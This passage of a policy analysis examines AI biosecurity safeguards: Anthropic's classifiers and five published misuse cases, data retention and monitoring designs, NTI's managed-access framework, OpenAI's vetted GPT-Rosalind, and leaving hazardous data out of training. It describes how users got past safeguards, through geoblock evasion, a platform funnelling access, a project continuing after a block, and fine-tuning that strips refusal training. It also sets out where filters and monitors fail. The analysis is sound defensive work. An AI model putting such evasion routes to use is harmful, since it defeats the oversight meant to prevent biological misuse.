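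Anthropic has not published the matching figure for harmful requests that the filter misses. A developer can reduce false alarms by training a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, which need not weaken protection, or by letting more borderline requests through, which may. Anthropic describes doing both. It says that the new classifier is better at subtle distinctions, and that it also narrowed a "safety margin" of requests it had been blocking although they were very probably harmless. The company checked that the classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research. Without the rate of misses before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection. An overall rate would probably be of little use to an attacker, so security is not a strong reason to withhold it.

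Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept that restriction. Better rules can prevent a filter from catching a question about a blood test, because almost nobody would ask it for a harmful reason. They help much less when the same request could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier would have correctly flagged their questions as work on a poison.

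### Five cases in which the purpose stayed unclear

The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are the best public evidence of how these safeguards work on real scientists. None of them involved Fable 5. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries.

| What the researcher wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful | The classifier blocked every exchange about it |
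| Several weeks of help with research on a virus of pandemic concern | Classifiers kept the work off the stronger models, so only Anthropic's weakest class of models helped |
| A complete grant application for research on how certain viruses resist the body's defences | Nothing was blocked, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of natural toxins and software to improve on them, with new medicines as the goal | The classifier let most of the work through, by design |
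| The redesign of several toxins by computer, for a national research programme | The classifier let most of the work through, by design |

The filter blocked the grant application, but it took human investigators to notice that the applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led them to look further. Anthropic later found that the project had continued despite the block and that Claude had given editorial help with some of its written results.

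The researcher who worked with the weakest models exchanged thousands of messages with them. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and it counts the case as a success because its filters kept the researcher from using a capable model. The judgement is plausible for models of that strength, but it is the company's own estimate, and nobody can say how the project would have gone without Claude.

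The unblocked grant application is harder to call a success. Opus 5 drafted the whole document in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Knowing how a virus resists the body's defences is as useful for preserving that ability as for removing it. Fable 5 passes its dual-use questions to Opus 5, so for work of this kind a fallback reduces the quality of the help without withholding it.

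The toxin projects passed because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these users were experts designing new compounds that cannot spread from person to person. Blocking every such project would also have blocked a good deal of drug discovery. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the most advanced biological abilities should go only to users whose legitimacy it has verified.

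The classifier blocked requests whose subject fell inside the restricted category, though the scientists' purposes were no clearer in those cases than in the ones that passed. This kind of classifier sorts requests by topic and uses the topic as a proxy for intent. That works acceptably for the few topics where almost any outside request is worrying, but poorly for the rest of biology.

Evidence from outside the conversation was ambiguous too. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and one had asked Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in progress reports. Someone hiding a weapons project might do both, but a legitimate scientist might also conceal a location to use a better model and keep a report vague to protect unpublished results. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes an unnamed specialist in AI and biosecurity who finds the cases "compatible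 with legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks" to get the help that American and European colleagues already have.

Anthropic claims that researchers linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use work and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, or present the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. The cases support its claim if the company has identified the users correctly, which outsiders cannot check. They cannot show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples it had found.

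The 30-day sweep in which Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts at "adversarial state institutions" comes closer to a sample. Gounder points out that the company did not say how many of these efforts had notable dual-use potential. Nor did it publish a similar sweep of universities in countries it serves, where some biologists presumably also do dual-use work. The sweep therefore cannot show that these institutions were unusual. Most of the work it found was ordinary civilian science, even among users the company picked out for their affiliations.

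### One company judging foreign scientists

Anthropic investigated these people, interpreted their work and closed their accounts without any outside body hearing their side. It withheld their names because exposure could endanger working scientists and, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Both are good reasons, but the secrecy also means no independent biologist can read the conversations and disagree. Anthropic shared its findings on the blocked grant application with government authorities, so an agency may now hold a file on scientists who have had no chance to respond to it.

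The company could close the accounts used for the toxin projects without deciding what the researchers intended, because they had broken its rule against using Claude from unsupported regions. This makes the bans easier to defend, but it also makes the suspicion about the researchers harder to assess. A scientist in a supported country could have done the same work without breaking this rule, and even a question about a school textbook breaks it if it comes from an unsupported country. The Forum notes that lists of sanctioned countries are often an imperfect match for actual threats.

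Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disputes the weight that Anthropic gave to military connections. He told Gounder that a military institute's research is not automatically part of a weapons programme, since the United States military also sponsors work on diseases that threaten its troops. He would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by examining the researcher's publications, the institution's connections, the funding source and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. In his view, nobody can determine from the published cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme.

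Anthropic can see the conversations but only part of the evidence on Koblentz's list. An intelligence agency may not have the conversations, but it could compare what Anthropic found with information the company lacks. It would hardly be a neutral judge of a rival country's scientists, however. Until the two kinds of evidence are combined, a company has enough reason to refuse its service but not enough to call someone a weapons scientist. Anthropic mostly kept to this distinction, although it published the cases as examples of "biological misuse", which suggests more than the company was willing to assert.

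Critics in the United States have mainly objected that the arrangement is voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, Gounder reports, but he considered it more serious that no government policy requires developers to check their models for such risks. Common Dreams quoted a similar complaint from Representative Greg Casar that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards. Such a review could establish whether a company's filters are strong enough, but the company would still have to judge whether a particular virologist is dangerous, and scientists would still need some way to contest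 that judgement.

### Keeping conversations long enough to see a pattern

Some misuse becomes visible only when someone reads many requests together. A company that deletes each conversation immediately can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot review them together later. For this reason, from 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, including Fable 5. The change affected business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

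By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The system deletes the conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. The company also promised not to train new models on the conversations.

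Even so, the loss of privacy falls mainly on innocent people. In the illustrative example, a reviewer who opened every flagged conversation would read about 10,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. Biologists' conversations may contain unpublished ideas, patient details or the structure of a valuable drug. Thieves can steal stored records, and courts can demand them.

The 30-day window also limits the benefit, because a laboratory project can take years and planning alone may take longer than that window. Flagged conversations are kept longer, but that helps only when a filter has caught something. Retention is probably more useful for catching a burst of attempts to defeat a filter than for catching a patient scientist whose separate questions all look normal.

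Customers objected strongly to Anthropic's data retention requirement. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy rules.

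OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related conversations. The data stay on the customer's computers, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined warning signal and does not see the conversations behind it. Axios notes that the system is for business customers and developers, not ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

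Anthropic announced its own alternative in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 businesses, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. They send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

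The two designs protect privacy in similar ways but warn different parties. OpenAI receives the warning itself but cannot read the text to check whether it is a false alarm, as most will be. Anthropic's design warns the customer, which can read the text and knows its own employees, so it is well placed to recognise a stolen password or a scientist acting alone. This design fails if the organisation itself is the problem. The platform behind the blocked grant application used a zero-retention service, and its operators were deliberately helping scientists to reach Claude, so warning them would have achieved nothing. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which organisations qualify.

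In late November 2026, 30-day retention was still the default for all of Anthropic's most capable models, including the new Fable 5.2, despite headlines that the company had dropped the requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible businesses could use the Fable models without retention in their own internal applications for a limited time, while they waited for the new system. Real-time classifiers still applied to these businesses, but Anthropic had no stored conversations to search for patterns.

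## Managed access to language models and biological AI tools

Under managed access, a developer checks who someone is before giving them access to a model, whereas filters screen requests by their wording, regardless of who sent them. Anthropic concluded from its five biological cases that only users it has verified should get its most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI had already released a biology model on the same principle. Biological AI tools need this approach even more because they have no way to assess a user's intent. In January 2026, NTI published a framework for deciding who should get access to which of these tools.

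### Access, secrecy, licences and filters

Under managed access, anyone who meets stated criteria can use a model, whereas no outsider can qualify to use a model that is kept secret. A licence sets terms of use for people who already have a model. Most scientists will respect the terms, but clicking "I agree" does not stop someone who is willing to lie. A filter does not check identity, so it treats a vaccine researcher and an impostor the same way if they type the same words.

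Developers usually combine these measures. NTI regards managed access as the foundation for monitoring and built-in safeguards, because open release defeats both. Biologists already accept similar arrangements for data. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms, and researchers who want human genetic data generally must meet much stricter conditions.

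### Four risk levels and two forms of access

NTI's framework, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, bases access on how dangerous a tool is and how much of it the user receives. At each level of risk, it sets one requirement for downloading the full model (code, training data and weights) and another for using it as a hosted service.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
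|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | People with a confirmed identity and a credible affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | People who also have a reason to use the tool | People with a confirmed identity and a credible affiliation |
| 4, high | People who also have a specific project that needs the tool | People who also have a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosting a tool relaxes the requirement by one step. A developer who wants many users therefore has a reason to host the tool, which also keeps it under the developer's control.

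The level depends mainly on how far someone could use the tool to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Carter and Butchello borrow a list of possible misuses for eight types of tool from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. They add three features that should move a tool to a higher level: training or testing on new experimental data that nobody else has, the ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism.

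Their level 1 example is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Their level 2 example is a large general model that was trained on sequences from many forms of life and whose results nobody has confirmed by experiment. A level 4 model would be trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its developers would have validated it with new experiments on how different variants behave.

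The model's low rating in the level 2 example can become outdated after release, because it depends partly on the lack of experimental confirmation, which other people can later supply. A team supplied this kind of confirmation for the Evo models, which are roughly the same type, when it used them to design working viruses. A developer can tighten access to a hosted tool when such a result appears, but not to copies that people already have.

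The checks become more demanding with each type of user.

| What the user has to establish | How the developer can check |
|---|---|
| Identity and affiliation | An automatic check of an email address or phone number, then an institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. For an unfamiliar institution, a website or other public information |
| A reason to use the tool | The checks above, plus a call or official identification, and evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. A training course on preventing misuse, if one exists |
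| A specific project | The checks above, plus funding documents, evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans |

The checks in the middle row are supposed to establish that someone has a reason to use the tool, but nearly all of them concern who the person is. Only the last row requires the developer to look at what the person intends to do. At level 4, a user of the hosted version never has to show project plans, so the developer has to rely on monitoring to learn what the user is doing with it.

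Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the way DNA makers vet their customers. DNA makers go further when an ordered sequence resembles part of a pathogen, and often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The lighter treatment of software is reasonable because a design has to be physically made before it can hurt anyone. For the same reason, the framework calls for additional oversight of tools connected to laboratory robots.

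### A gene-therapy model at level 3

Many gene therapies travel into a patient's cells inside a modified virus that does not cause disease. Some patients are already immune to the virus, so their bodies attack the treatment before it can work. NTI gives the example of a model trained on the genomes of such a virus to design versions that these patients' immune systems do not recognise.

To rate the model, its developer would first ask what an attacker could want from it. Avoiding immunity helps a patient but would also make a dangerous virus worse, so level 1 is too low. But the model is unlikely to work for other viruses, which counts against level 4. Carter and Butchello choose level 3, but they give no formula for weighing the two considerations, and another careful developer might choose differently.

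Suppose a doctoral student at a hospital wants to try the model on a few designs. If the developer hosts it, she needs only a confirmed email address and an affiliation with the hospital. If she wants her own copy, the developer should also call her or see identification, and look for some sign that she works in the field. She would then accept a licence that forbids sharing the model, preferably by signing it rather than clicking. As an intermediate option, some hosted services let users retrain a model on their own data without receiving the weights, so she could adapt the model to her patients and still face only the lighter check.

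The developer must also decide whether to publish the code and training data. Anyone with both and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so withholding the weights restricts access only when training is expensive. A model of one small virus may well be cheap to train, so its developer would probably have to restrict the data too. Releasing only the code is safer, and it may be enough for other scientists to judge what is new about the method.

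If the developer later retrained the model on a wider range of viruses and added new laboratory results, the model would move towards level 4. The student would then need evidence of a specific project to download the new version, and the hosted service would require the checks she had passed to download the earlier one.

### What the framework leaves unsettled

To build the framework, Carter and Butchello first interviewed people behind six databases, tools and other resources who had introduced or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version, circulated a full draft and discussed it at an online workshop in September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed. This method works well for finding practical obstacles, but it cannot measure how many attackers the checks would stop or how many honest scientists they would turn away.

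The guidance is presented as a starting point, and its hardest step is rating how much a biological AI tool would help someone misuse biology. No established method exists for measuring this, and most developers lack the expertise to devise one. In the case studies, even organisations that believed their tools carried some risk had usually reached that judgement ad hoc.

Oversight of hosted tools is also undeveloped. NTI suggests monitoring the number and pattern of a user's requests, checking inputs for signs of a high-risk pathogen, and re-verifying heavy users. A few participants wanted a link to law enforcement where the evidence warranted it. Carter and Butchello concede that many such methods need investment before they can catch real dangers without obstructing useful work. There is no standard licence for these tools either, so each organisation pays its own lawyers to write one.

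### Tiers with a commercial purpose

Some companies had tiered access before the framework existed. According to NTI, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3, a large protein model, as a hosted service. It also openly releases a smaller version, trained without some hazardous data, for academic research.

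AlphaFold 3's access tiers resemble the framework's, but a biosecurity expert would set them differently. The model predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, which is close to the framework's example for level 1, where anyone could have the weights. Google DeepMind's rule also favours a small university laboratory over a drug company with excellent security. This makes little sense as protection against weapons, but it suits a company that hopes to earn money from drug discovery and does not want to equip its competitors.

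Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has published results from its drug-design model but, for commercial reasons, has released neither the weights nor a public service. Only the company and its partners can use the model, which keeps it from attackers and may reduce misuse as much as any vetting scheme would.

It is still hard to call this a safety practice. The company would have the same reason to withhold a harmless model, and would lose that reason if selling access became more profitable. The decision doesn't show other developers which abilities should be restricted, and it gives scientists who could use the model safely no criteria to meet. A regulator can treat the model as inaccessible for now, but should not assume it will stay that way. Because motives are often mixed, as NTI acknowledges, a fairer test of a restriction is whether the company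 has assessed the danger and said what would lead it to tighten or relax the restriction.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI relies much more heavily on vetting for its biology model, GPT‑Rosalind. The company launched it in April 2026 for business customers in the United States, including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong governance and safety oversight, and keep the model within a secure environment that only approved people can enter. The company later extended access to eligible organisations worldwide, and the model left preview in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, qualified organisations without an enterprise account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages.

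OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the June version differs from GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. OpenAI trained it further on the life sciences and trained it not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It runs without the automated monitors that OpenAI uses to block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available models. OpenAI treats vetting as the main safeguard, although it had rated the model High for biological and chemical risk.

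The company's tests suggest that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is modestly better than GPT-5.5 at biology. It scored 63.4% against 58.8% on a broad set of research tasks, and 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about real laboratory work. It did slightly worse on virology troubleshooting, for which it had no special training, scoring 51.2% against 53.7%. So vetted scientists benefit mostly from the model's willingness to answer their questions, and less from its greater ability in biology. Researchers who are often interrupted by ordinary safeguards may find the answers more valuable than the added ability.

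Is it reasonable to stop blocking answers once the users are vetted? The illustrative filter described earlier caught 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. With one harmful conversation in a million, about one flag in 10,500 was genuine. Now suppose that vetting excludes 90% of harmful conversations and 20% of harmless ones. On average, 0.1 harmful and 800,000 harmless conversations remain, so the filter produces

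false alarms = 0.01 × 800,000 = 8,000

true alarms = 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

and only about one flag in 84,000 is genuine. Each attack prevented by blocking would cost eight times as many needless interruptions as before. The interruptions would also fall on professional biologists, for whom they matter most.

This supports OpenAI's choice only up to a point. A harmful user who gets through vetting is likely to be a skilled scientist with a laboratory, and could do more damage than the average impostor. Monitoring may identify that person, but only after the model has answered. OpenAI could keep real-time blocking for a very small set of requests that hardly any approved project needs, with little disruption to legitimate users.

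After admitting a customer, OpenAI looks for misuse using classifiers, warning signs in accounts, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It compares what an organisation does with the purpose it approved, and may request more information, restrict access or withdraw it. The approved purpose gives OpenAI useful context that it lacks when filtering requests from the general public. For example, a question about how a virus escapes immunity is hard to judge on its own, but it deserves a closer look if it comes from a company approved to work on heart drugs.

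### How the company criteria compare

OpenAI's conditions overlap with NTI's checks, but OpenAI vets an organisation and NTI vets a person.

| What the developer checks | NTI's framework | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contact details, with a call or official identification for riskier tools | Business verification and compliance screening, except for government applicants |
| Scientific standing | Affiliation, publications or other links to the scientific community | A legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field |
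| Purpose | Project documents, only for a full copy of a level 4 tool | A credible use with clear public benefit |
| Oversight by the institution | One of the possible checks on a level 4 project | Required of every customer |
| Security | Licence terms, and technical limits on copying where possible | Strong access controls, and measures against misuse by insiders |

OpenAI asks for more in most respects, understandably, because its model can help with many more tasks than a typical biological AI tool. But it lets the customer choose individual users. The customer must give access only to people with a legitimate need and remove it when that need ends. A university or drug company knows its own staff far better than OpenAI could. However, a single careless customer can undermine the arrangement, so OpenAI has to find out which customers are the least careful.

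Government bodies have a separate route to GPT-Rosalind for approved work on biodefence and public health. OpenAI has also been building the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company and want fewer restrictions on its other services. OpenAI considers the institutions' biosafety and security controls, among other factors. In its description of the programme, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

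Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use the filtered version, Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. Biologists apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic invites these applications on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but lists no eligibility criteria there, so readers cannot use the page to compare its criteria with OpenAI's. NTI recommends criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. A scientist whom Anthropic turned down would find it hard to contest the decision without knowing the criteria.

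Vetted Mythos users are still subject to the 30-day retention rule. For now, Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers keep an existing exemption, but it mentions no exemption for life scientists. Meeting a developer's own criteria may also not be enough to get access. Anthropic withdrew an earlier version, Mythos 5, and restored it to a set of American organisations only after the American government approved.

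### Who gets left out

Signs that a user is legitimate tend to favour people who already have advantages. A professor at a famous university has an institutional address, a long list of publications and a biosafety office. A good scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have none of these, and an independent researcher may not have an employer. Carter and Butchello call this bias a central concern, especially for the Global South. The participants they name all work for organisations in the United States or Europe, so the people most likely to be excluded had little part in designing the checks.

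NTI would let applicants give a reasonable explanation in place of a missing credential. One interviewee wanted a person to make the decision, because an automated check would reject anyone unusual. This flexibility would help honest applicants, but a practised liar can also give a reasonable explanation. NTI accepts that risk at the framework's lower levels, where a mistake would do less harm.

OpenAI's programme leaves less room for exceptions. Its managed workspace removes one obstacle for a small institute, but the institute still has to show strong governance and security. An individual with no organisation does not meet the criteria. They could apply through a university or a shared laboratory willing to take responsibility for the work. Developers could make this easier by letting an established scientist or a professional society vouch for someone without credentials.

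Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of NTI's interviewees warned that researchers might fear losing their funding or being intimidated because of what they study. Others doubted that foreign users would trust a platform run by an American government laboratory. A host can reduce these fears by recording only what it needs and promising not to share applications for unrelated purposes, though a court or government might still demand the applications.

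The strongest reply to the charge of unfairness is that hosting can give access to many people whom open release leaves out. Free weights are of little use to someone who has no powerful computer and cannot install the software. In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude designed proteins using open-source models, with a budget of up to $10,000 of computing for each target, or roughly 2,500 hours on a leading graphics processor. Anthropic accepts that the vast majority of protein designers could not afford this, although all of them could have downloaded the models.

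A hosted service can supply the computing and a simple interface. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, an online collection of tools for analysing biological data, as a service that had widened access in this way. But if the host charges users the full cost, the poorest laboratories still cannot afford access. Some companies are subsidising general access for scientists. Anthropic, for example, is offering 10,000 subscriptions free or at a discount for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Virologists with a subsidised subscription must still be vetted before they can use Mythos.

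Making a tool easier to use also helps people who intend harm, particularly novices who could not otherwise use the software. That is a good reason to check users of the riskier hosted tools, but not to prefer open release, which gives skilled attackers full access to the tools and leaves the least equipped scientists with nothing they can run.

### Repeating someone else's results

Restricted models make it harder for scientists to check one another's work. A reader who can only send requests to a hosted tool cannot check its training data for errors or for examples that its developers also used to test it. The host may also change the model between the original study and the attempt to repeat it. OpenAI promises its customers the latest Rosalind models as it releases them, which is good for drug discovery, but a biologist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the version used in the original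 study.

Journals and funders often require authors to share their data and code, so restricting access to a tool can prevent its developers from publishing. NTI's case studies include a group at an American national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States. Its government sponsor restricted access to the model, and the group found very few journals willing to publish results from a model that readers could not access. University scientists would feel this pressure more than a government laboratory does because their careers depend on publications.

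Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A journal could name a few reviewers, and the developer could give them the full model under a signed agreement. Microsoft tried something similar in its recent study of DNA screening, with several tiers of access to the riskier data and software. Hosts can also keep old versions running so that others can repeat a calculation exactly. These measures would let outsiders confirm most published results. However, a handful of approved reviewers will miss errors that a whole field would find, and critics of the developer may have trouble getting approved.

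The loss of reproducibility is easier to justify for some tools than for others. If a level 4 model could materially help someone cause a pandemic, slower and more limited checking of its results is a modest sacrifice. Users of a hosted level 2 tool need no vetting, and getting a full copy requires only a short registration. Most of the damage to reproducibility would come from developers who restrict harmless tools to protect a commercial advantage and cite biosecurity as the reason.

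### Vetting on a small budget

The framework requires a lot of work from small teams. Checking an email address takes seconds, and many of NTI's interviewees thought simple registration would not be much of a burden. But an academic group has to keep even this going for years while students and staff come and go. At the higher levels, somebody has to make calls and read project plans. If 2,000 people applied each year and each application took half an hour, the work would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, and few research grants pay for that.

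Larger organisations find it easier to manage access to their tools. Staff at two national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had no difficulty with computing, staffing or legal agreements. A small international organisation worried about legal fees and the time needed to verify each user. A shared platform could solve this by hosting many tools and vetting each scientist once. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its own tools. Companies such as Tamarind Bio already host biological AI tools commercially, and Hugging Face can require users to register before they download a model.

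A shared platform would also apply the same criteria to everyone, which hundreds of separate groups could not. It would be expensive to run, and because the whole field would share its rules, it would need an appeals process. NTI expects relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, so funders could start by paying for hosting and vetting for those tools and leave the rest alone.

### Scientists with good credentials

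Vetting works best against people who have no legitimate reason to use a dangerous tool, and much less well against a trained scientist with a respectable job. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, but if the Bureau was right, the attacker could have met nearly every condition in the framework.

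Anthropic's five biological cases, which Gounder notes all involved scientists, raise the same difficulty. If the blocked grant application had succeeded, the applicants would have had the kind of funding document that the framework accepts as evidence of a legitimate project. Their institute could also have confirmed its support. Such documents show that a project is real and that somebody approved it, but a developer still has to decide whether to trust the funder and the institute.

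None of the biological cases that Anthropic reported involved a Mythos model. This is only weak evidence that vetting works, because the company had given few organisations access to Mythos, and the cases also did not involve Fable, which anyone can use without vetting.

Managed access still makes an insider's position more difficult. The developer knows whom to investigate and can suspend one person or a whole institution. Colleagues and security staff may notice work that does not match the approved project. Requiring two people to authorise the most sensitive uses would force a lone attacker to deceive or recruit a colleague. These measures do little against an institution that is itself running a weapons programme, because its own staff would approve the work. Developers need governments' help to recognise such institutions, and some risk will remain even then.

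### When an open tool does the same job

Restricting a tool achieves little if an equally good one is free to download, because the restriction burdens honest users and anyone else can use the open tool instead. Most biological AI tools are at least partly open, and companies that restrict their own models are helping to improve the open ones. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had made more than 30 open-source biomolecular models run about four times as fast on average, and that the company was releasing all the improved code.

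Anthropic's position may be consistent. Many tools for predicting or designing proteins carry little risk, and making them cheaper helps poor laboratories that managed access might exclude. But it also helps anyone who wants to combine open tools with a capable agent on a private computer. A developer should rate each open tool's risk before speeding it up, as it would before releasing its own tool.

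Restricted models do not keep their advantage for long. In Anthropic's test of protein design, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a class of models that Anthropic sells without vetting, scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. Companies therefore have to keep reconsidering which abilities should require vetting, and either apply the same rules to newer models or filter them well enough that vetting is unnecessary.

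Restricting access to the few tools that have no open equivalent can deny an attacker something useful until an open equivalent appears. The developers of level 3 and 4 tools are probably few enough to consult one another before publishing, so that none accidentally undermines the others' restrictions.

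## Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs a safeguard that stays in every copy. The main candidate is data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it.

Refusal training is easy to undo in a published model because the model still contains the dangerous information. If developers leave that information out of the training data, an attacker must find it and then train the model on it. This approach also suits biological AI tools, which cannot refuse requests.

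### What the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

The best-documented case is Evo 2, a genome model. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues removed from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Because they published the model's weights, code and training data, they could not have restricted the model after release. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes the removal. It was posted in February 2025, and Nature published the final version in March 2026.

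Brixi and colleagues checked the effect by measuring perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. They report high perplexity on the excluded viruses. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, GovAI, April 2026) reports a later test in which a smaller version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of about 3.6 on viruses that infect humans. That is only slightly better than guessing, though much DNA is hard for any model to predict.

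Brixi and colleagues also used Evo 2 to predict how mutations would affect protein function. Its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements for proteins from viruses that infect humans, but they were competitive with those of leading protein models for bacterial and human proteins. When the team tried to make Evo 2 generate proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random.

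In these tests, Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses and well on other subjects. The team did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so the tests do not show whether excluding them weakened its performance on those other subjects.

Similarly, Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving viral proteins out of the training data for EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests.

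### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Removing a virus from a genome database is fairly simple, because each entry names the organism. Filtering a language model's training text is harder, because it contains hundreds of millions of documents, and a dangerous fact may take up two sentences of an otherwise harmless document.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep hazardous documents out of training data. It first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from specialist papers. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stayed in. A small classifier could then examine the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

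The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used unfiltered text for one model. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on this set without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder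 format. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, but by less than the best methods applied after training. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering's clearest advantage was that it was hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training quickly undid those other safeguards even when it had no harmful purpose, which matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own needs.

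A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model, so the extra help may be small. A company that hosts its model could even use this by connecting vetted scientists to a restricted library, while other users get a model that lacks the knowledge. The team also trained the filtered models on invented facts about dangerous biology, one of the experimental safeguards on the Frontier Model Forum's list, but this did not make the models safer and often raised their scores.

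Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a cut-off. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the hazardous questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance:

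(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

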